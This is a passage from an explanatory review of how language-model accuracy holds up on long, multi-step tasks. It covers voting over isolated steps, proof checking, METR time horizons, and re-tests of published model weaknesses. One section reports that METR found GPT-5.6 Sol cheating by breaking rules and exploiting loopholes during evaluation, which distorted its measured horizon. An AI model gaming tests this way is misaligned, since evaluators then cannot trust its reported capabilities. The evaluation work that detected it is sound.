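They conclude that training cannot remove the decline because it comes from the transformer's architecture. Their main evidence is that training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of ideal length raised its accuracy on deep problems by only 0.9 points. They acknowledge that this is a small amount of imitation training on one small model. Wang and colleagues' run up to depth 8 used about 200,000 attempts with rewards, and that kind of training did extend the depth their model could handle. In work by He and colleagues, tiny transformers that wrote down every arrangement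 tracked 128 rearrangements of five cups without a mistake. Those models were given the moves, but finding the moves in the swapping task is also easy, because repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order reaches the target in the fewest possible swaps.

The proposed mechanism does not establish a ceiling either. Guo and colleagues calculate that attention could distinguish far more arrangements than the task requires, so capacity isn't the limit. They suggest that attention spreads over more text as the reasoning grows. They measured such a spread, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the slip rate, and they did not measure the process that would have to account for the rest. The decline is real for these models, but the evidence does not show that training could never prevent it.

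### Splitting the task and voting on each step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* takes the opposite approach to a tool that solves the whole problem. The model still makes every move, but a surrounding program keeps each job tiny. The task is the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the program does the following:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. It leaves out everything else that has happened.
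2. It asks for one move and the position that results.
3. It discards any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
4. It keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, and passes the winning position to the next call.

Step 3 works because long answers are more likely to be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones.

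Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for a vote. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ),

and the whole task of *s* steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power *s*. The table gives the resulting percentage of flawless runs over the full 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 6 | Lead of 8 |
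|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 98 |
| 99% | 0 | 34 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 35 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error. If it samples each step repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes, it is almost certain to complete a million. Each extra vote in the required lead, *k*, multiplies the odds against an error at each step by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the step accuracy. That factor is about a thousand here, so a small increase in *k* makes much longer tasks feasible.

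The number of calls is about *s* × *k* / (2*p* − 1), so a million moves at 99.9% accuracy with a lead of three take a little over three million calls. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows as *s* × ln(*s*). A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four. If each call had to produce many moves, the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two answers would count as agreeing only if every move matched.

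The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini, a model without reasoning training, because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they considered. With *k* = 3, it completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only the first few votes, and one needed 18 rounds. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same, whereas errors seemed to become more frequent in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests. Each call receives only the current position, so neither a long text nor a history of mistakes can make later moves harder. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the run as a large-scale example of its theory's recommendation to divide a deep task into small claims and check each of them against redundant answers.

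The run shows that a very long flawless execution does not require a very large model. But the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step, and the formula requires the right answer to be more likely than the leading wrong one at every step.

### Steps that voting cannot rescue

*LEAD* applied the same method to Checker Jumping and found that this requirement is not always met. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. In Checker Jumping, it was nearly perfect on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors more likely on those few steps. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and under 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

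After a move that extended a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one checker out when it wrote the new position, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The models mostly made these simple errors at different steps, so the errors came more from the particular model than from the puzzle, and having several models vote might correct some of them.

A system of isolated calls cannot recover after such an error. The next call receives a board with a missing checker and no record of how the board got that way, so it has nothing to compare the board with. Splitting the task removes the history that causes self-conditioning, along with the evidence a model would need to detect a mistake.

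LEAD restores a little of that history. It first collects several isolated answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they differ, it has the model write the next eight steps, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the disputed step. On one hard step with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two steps earlier and worked forward to it.

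With isolated steps and voting, o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers of each colour. With LEAD, it solved 76% of puzzles with 13, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323. For o4-mini with 13 checkers, one solution took about 460,000 tokens with isolated steps, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. Each of GPT-5.2's solutions with 17 checkers took 43.5 million tokens, or about 135,000 per move. A short conventional program could carry out the same supplied strategy with almost no computation, so the experiment is useful for what it shows about errors.

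### Proofs that a computer checks

A vote can only compare a model's answers with each other. A proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step even when every answer contains it. Suppose a proof has 100,000 steps and a model gets each one right in half of its attempts. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is effectively zero. If a checker tests every attempt and the model tries again after each failure, it needs about 200,000 attempts and ends with no wrong steps. A longer proof takes proportionally more attempts, but accuracy does not fall. In the two-state model of recovery, the checker catches every slip as it happens.

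Two projects in 2026 showed how much AI agents can prove when a computer checks their work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

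The calculation above assumes that somebody has already laid out the steps of the proof. A checker cannot find those steps. It can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help prove the theorem. It also cannot check whether the formal statement of a theorem expresses what mathematicians meant by it, so people still have to read the definitions.

### What a system's success says about the model

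None of this flattens the accuracy curve of the model inside the system. The million-step run is not evidence that GPT-4.1-mini could write out a 20-disk solution by itself, and a proof written with a checker's help doesn't show how many steps the model would get right without the checker. The success of such systems therefore doesn't refute the claim that a model working alone loses accuracy as depth grows.

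Claims about what language models can be used for should be judged by the reliability of the whole system, since that is what matters to someone who needs a correct proof or a finished tower. LeCun concluded from the formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ that only a major redesign could fix compounding errors, but the million-step system left the model unchanged and added a simple loop that queries it repeatedly and counts votes. If that loop counts as a redesign, the objection no longer concerns how language models produce text.

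The model still has to meet a minimum standard, and size can help it do so. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at every step. Checking works as long as the model has some chance of producing a valid step, though a small chance makes the process slow and computationally intensive. A larger model that makes fewer slips reduces the computation needed in either case, and it may allow voting to succeed on steps where it would otherwise fail.

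The harder condition is that somebody has to divide the task into steps and recognise when a step is correct. This is easy for a chain of forty ages. A program can ask 39 times who comes next after a given person and settle each answer by a vote, although every call must still find one statement in the shuffled list. According to the million-step study, finding such divisions automatically is an open problem. Much ordinary work, such as tracing a fault through an unfamiliar program or planning a study, has no list of steps and no complete checker, so a system has to rely on the model's own judgement of what to do next and whether the last step worked.

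## Long real tasks: time horizons and reliability

METR measures time horizons on tasks that don't come with a list of steps, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In debugging, for instance, each fix can reveal a new problem.

### From human time to a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that takes one person 30 minutes and another two hours therefore counts as a one-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people come to the project cold, like a new employee or a freelancer, so somebody who already knew the code would often be faster. The model attempts the same task several times with the help of tools, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR then fits a curve to the results:

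success(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotting success against the logarithm of *t* gives an S-shaped logistic curve. The 80% time horizon is the value of *t* at which success is 80%. There, (*t*/*h*)ᵝ is 1/4, so *t* = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

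The time horizon measures how much human work a task takes. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR wants tasks whose later parts depend on the earlier ones, which makes human time somewhat like depth. But an eight-hour job may also require more knowledge than a one-hour job, or a new idea, so a fall in success on METR's longer tasks is not in itself a failure of robustness.

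### The record from March 2025 to November 2026

In its first paper, in March 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in December. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

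In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). Based on these estimates, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

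On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

It is unclear how much of this growth comes from scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites evidence that the horizon grows as a power law in training computation, though some of those horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. It attributes this growth to an error rate per step that falls as a power law, as the horizon formula would suggest. But developers changed their training methods over the same period, and *METR Time Horizons* links the faster recent growth to rising spending on reinforcement learning. METR's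 record of successive products cannot separate the effect of scale from that of changes in training methods.

### Ord's half-life

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler reading of METR's first results. It assumes that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This is the formula *p*ⁿ again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A model with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

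By the horizon formula, the horizon at a success rate *q* is proportional to ln(*q*). If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon at *q* is therefore

*t* = *h* × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5).

For *q* = 80% the fraction is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. Ord saw the approximate fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that models recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

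The table compares the prediction with METR's figures. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes those for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 1 h | about 3 h 50 min |

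The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the error grows with each successive model. From the first row to the last, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. *BRIDGE* (2026) inferred human times from model performance instead of timing people, and its results are closer to Ord's prediction, with an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about two hours.

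METR reads both horizons in each of the table's pairs off one curve with only two adjustable numbers, *h* and β, so they are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa, one of the first paper's main authors, explained in a January note for METR (2026) that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes less steep. The growing gap between the two horizons may therefore come partly from how the curve is fitted.

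In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model of how long things last. In this model, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −(*t*/*h*)ᵏ, where *h* is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that *k* was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most. For people it was 0.37, so even with the same 50% horizon they would do better than models on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord also noticed that as models improved over the years, their failure rate fell throughout a task but *k* hardly changed.

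The curves give similar results near the 50% horizon but very different ones far from it. The table applies each curve to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with β chosen to match its published 80% horizon.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on tasks of about 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 min | 2 min | 0.1% |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 min | 29 seconds | 13% |
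| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 21 min | 7 seconds | 6% |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but in Ord's comparison their estimates of the 99% horizon differed by a factor of twenty. He concluded that nobody knows how long a task models can complete with that reliability.

### Does a model become safer as it goes?

METR's curves can't show whether a model that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. Suppose a model fails at a rate of 1% per minute of human work on half of all tasks, and at 0.1% on the other half. Nearly all its successes on long tasks then come from the easier half, so the overall failure rate seems to drop from 0.55% per minute towards 0.1%, even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved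 that curves shaped like METR's, unless unusually steep, are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, and the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. If the rate rises during a task, making the task longer lowers the chance of success more than repeating it does, so the four-run horizon shrinks by less. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

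Zhao could rule out a constant or falling average failure rate for all five leading models on METR's original set of tasks, given several assumptions, including that separate runs of a task fail independently and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. On the newer set, Zhao could rule it out for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when using only the tasks for which METR had timed people directly.

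A rising rate could mean that errors build up within a task, or that tasks get harder for models faster than human completion times suggest. Zhao points out that we can't tell which from METR's data, because METR never observes one task at several lengths. The controlled experiments do vary the length of a single task, and Sinha and colleagues found in theirs that step accuracy declined as the task went on. These experiments are therefore better evidence on this point, though their tasks are artificial.

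### Long tasks that turn out easier

Some models do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better on tasks of eight to sixteen hours than on those of two to four. A curve in which success always falls as tasks get longer cannot represent this pattern. The two-to-four-hour group is small and consists mostly of cybersecurity tasks, so these models may simply have been weaker at cybersecurity.

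Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related irregularity in the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability within that interval lengthens a model's time horizon a lot. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, so its successors crossed this interval on the way to an hour. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

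Failures on very short tasks also distort the results. Leading models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming less steep everywhere. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. That made the 80% horizon roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A few failures on easy tasks could therefore explain much of the gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons.

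Barry also tried a version of the curve with the same steepness for every model, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's version. This fits Ord's observation that newer models' curves have shifted towards longer tasks without flattening. But the evidence is weak, because a real difference in steepness would be hard to detect with so few tasks.

### How far to trust a single figure

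The margins of error are very wide for the best models. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the few public tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model was unusually good at one public group of machine-learning tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

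The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and relied on an expert's judgement. Barry calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in such noisy data are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

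These errors affect the rate of growth much less. If METR's human times were all twice the true ones, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results under a range of assumptions about human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would look too short and the growth too slow. The data that could settle this are not public.

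Cheating causes a different kind of uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported that this rule gave the model a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

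The higher figure is nine times the length of METR's longest task, so it comes more from the formula than from measurement. But the lower figure may be too low, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have done the work honestly.

### Work that is harder to grade

Every task in METR's earlier sets could be checked automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

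Tests in workplaces give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, METR's scale implies time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's.

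Naam's ratios are uncertain because he inferred the models' horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements of these models. The human times may also differ. A company's staff know their own code and would finish the same job sooner than METR's freelancers, so it would count as a shorter task. That difference alone probably couldn't explain a factor of 33.

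Time horizons also vary widely between fields. METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models misread what was on it. A 12-hour horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to how long a task the same model can manage in other fields.

### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. METR's results lie in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected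 if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

This is easier for a user to work with than random failure, because some jobs are safe to hand over once the user knows which they are. It also means that retrying a failed job often won't help. Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether one asks about a task of typical difficulty or about all tasks of a given length together.

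Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. Kwa gives 98% as the minimum for some work that is critical or hard to check, but METR cannot measure horizons at 99%. He estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at every length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

One can instead ask how reliably models do things that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions written at Google, in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

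Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated runs and related versions of a question, their average score fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 7.6 points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent.

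Independent random errors would explain most of the drop among the best models, since four tries at 97% accuracy would all succeed only 89% of the time. The test is evidence that these models sometimes get questions wrong that they are able to answer, whereas on METR's tasks many failures recur at every attempt. If a model were as unreliable on every step of a long job as it is on these questions, and never corrected itself, its chance of completing the job would fall to about half at 22 steps.

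That calculation is too pessimistic for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly to be hard for models. Each family began with a question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four tries. Questions about images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the models are probably more reliable on text than they are on average. Longer reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images.

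## Do the gaps close? Re-tests and forecasts

Developers have already replaced many of the models whose failures the preceding sections describe. The best argument that capability gains will close the gap is that the newest models no longer have the weaknesses researchers published a year or two earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that results from mid-2023 gave OpenAI confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Three years later, he writes, such models operate computers and carry out research projects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. If earlier weaknesses disappeared this quickly, anyone who expects the current ones to last needs to give a reason.

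### Fifty findings tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, checked how often published weaknesses disappear. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They measured each effect as a share of the one in the original paper and fitted a trend against the models' release dates. A finding counts as expired if the trend's value for 30 September 2026 is a fifth or less of the original effect. For example, if a paper had reported that some change to a question lowers models' accuracy by 20 points, the finding would expire once the trend fell to 4 points.

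| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, two-hop questions, instructions spread over several turns |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models that act as judges favouring their own answers |

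Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, compared with 17 of the other 41. With only nine findings about reasoning, the higher share could easily be due to chance.

Queen and Zou describe several of the weakened findings as structural limits. A model with the reversal curse learns a fact in one direction but fails to use it in the other. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when given the mother's name and asked for her son. Models also struggle with two-hop questions, which require them to combine two facts. Both weaknesses have shrunk, but more than a fifth of the original effect remains on the fitted trend.

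The study is strong evidence that particular failures fade, but it can't show that scale is the cause, because its trend follows release dates rather than model size. The panel also mixes small and large models, so an effect can disappear from the overall trend while remaining strong in some of them. Developers are most likely to notice and train against widely cited failures, so less famous weaknesses may last longer.

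The turnover is also a reason to check which models a study tested. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's work, Turner (2026) cites an April 2026 journal article that compares doctoral students with "generative AI" but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 records and finds that the newest model in some studies was three weeks old at publication, while other studies relied on models about 21 months old.

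### Knowing two facts and combining them

Press and colleagues' 2022 paper *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* is one of the best-known arguments that size alone does not teach a model to combine what it knows. It used two-hop questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" To answer, a model has to know that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono, and combine the two facts. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two parts it answers correctly when asked separately.

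In the GPT-3 family, this gap stayed at roughly 40% as the models grew. The larger models still answered more two-hop questions, because they knew more facts. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20% of the questions, a large one knows both for 80%, and each combines them successfully in 60% of those cases. Their scores are 12% and 48%, but the gap is 40% for both. From the scores alone, the larger model would seem better at combining facts.

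Press and colleagues also narrowed the gap without using a larger model, by having the same model write out and answer the intermediate questions first. The gap therefore appears mainly when models answer immediately, and reasoning models can usually avoid it by writing out the intermediate steps.

Overall accuracy on such questions can also fall because models fail to recall the individual facts. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes experiments by Google Research and the Technion in which the two models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. If a model can recall each fact directly with a probability of two-thirds, it will recall both facts for a two-hop question only 44% of the time, which limits its accuracy even if it combines them perfectly. Press and colleagues excluded such cases by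 testing each part separately, but tests that report only the final score include them.

Post-training also affects how well models chain facts. Researchers compared four post-training methods on chains of 2 to 11 dated facts. Some of the resulting models knew the single facts about equally well but differed by more than 40 percentage points in how often they could chain them. A gap that stays constant across the sizes of one model family can therefore change substantially with a different training method.

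### Multiplying longer numbers

In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The method taught in schools needs nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit numbers, plus additions. If GPT-4 had followed this method with a constant error rate per product, its accuracy on four-digit numbers would have been about 39%. Either the longer problem made each operation less reliable, or the model was not following the method at all.

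Dziri and colleagues favoured the latter explanation. They trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems, and it became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models had learned to match pieces of calculations seen in training rather than a procedure that works for any length.

By 2026 models had become far better at arithmetic. Queen and Zou count the failures at arithmetic in other number bases among the expired findings, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both correctly answered all 500 questions in a test of arithmetic without written steps. These results show that models now pass tests of a fixed difficulty. But neither repeats the experiment in *Faith and Fate* with ever longer numbers, so they don't show whether accuracy still collapses at some greater number of digits.

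### Answers without written steps in 2026

Tests without written reasoning come closest to measuring how much a model can work out in its layers alone. Ward, Gould and Woodruff published a suite of such tests, Think Fast, in June 2026. Most of its tasks allow the model only one token of output. They used human completion times to convert the results into a time horizon, as METR does. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from less than a minute to about an hour.

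In September, researchers ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's interface, the model used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the reasoning tasks.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop lookup, up to ten hops | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
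| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37 | 70 |
| ARC-AGI-2, inferring a rule from coloured grids | 1 | 55 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3 | 35 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number grid with arithmetic clues | 3 | 15 |

The gain on multi-hop lookup matters most here because the number of hops measures depth fairly directly. Astra made no mistakes in 1,000 questions, so its accuracy did not fall as the number of hops rose to ten. It improved much less on Sudoku and KenKen, which usually involve trying a number, finding a contradiction and going back. That is hard to do without writing anything down.

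Because the results are uneven, a single time horizon for Astra means little. The suite's usual method gives 2.5 hours, with a lower bound of 13 minutes and no useful upper bound, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks and the suite contains few long ones. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The testers' own best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. One critic objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on tasks of two to four hours. On individual tasks, Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics and 15 seconds for KenKen.

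A separate, smaller test shows where Astra's accuracy does fall with depth. A researcher wrote 24 questions, so the answers were unlikely to have been in the training data, and asked Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each question at least 20 times. One series involves a European capital whose airport is named after an inventor. It asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The easiest version names the capital, and each harder version replaces the previous version's starting point with a clue to it. The step counts below include counting the letters and finding the element.

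| Starting point in the question | Steps | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 30 | 100 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 0 | 70 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 4 | 62 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 0 | 20 |

Replacing "Ulm" with "Einstein's birth city" lowered Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, although Einstein's birthplace is well known. This looks like the weakness that Press and colleagues described, but it now appears after several steps instead of two. Repeated runs of one series can't show how common the weakness is, and the difference between four and five steps could be due to chance. The researcher estimated that Astra's limit on questions with some rarer facts was around four or five hops, compared with two or three for Sol.

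A person who knew all the relevant facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, whereas Astra, without writing out any steps, solves some mathematics problems that take people much longer. How long a person takes is evidently a poor guide to how many dependent steps a question requires.

The ten-hop lookup and the six-step question may differ because their facts come from different sources. A model can't recall who a city's airport is named after until it has identified the city. It has to recall each fact in turn from its parameters, in successively later layers, and each recall can fail.

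### Scale, training or repeated layers

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their base models, which have only learned to predict text, have lower perplexity. This is the best evidence that pretraining itself improves this kind of reasoning. Perplexity is a rescaled version of the loss in the scaling laws. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

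Since more parameters, data and computation lower the loss, this finding connects scale to reasoning more directly than a comparison of finished products does. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the abilities of the finished models without written steps. But a better design or better data can also lower perplexity, so the correlation does not show that adding parameters would be enough. The relationship was even reversed on the padded questions that Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg used in 2024.

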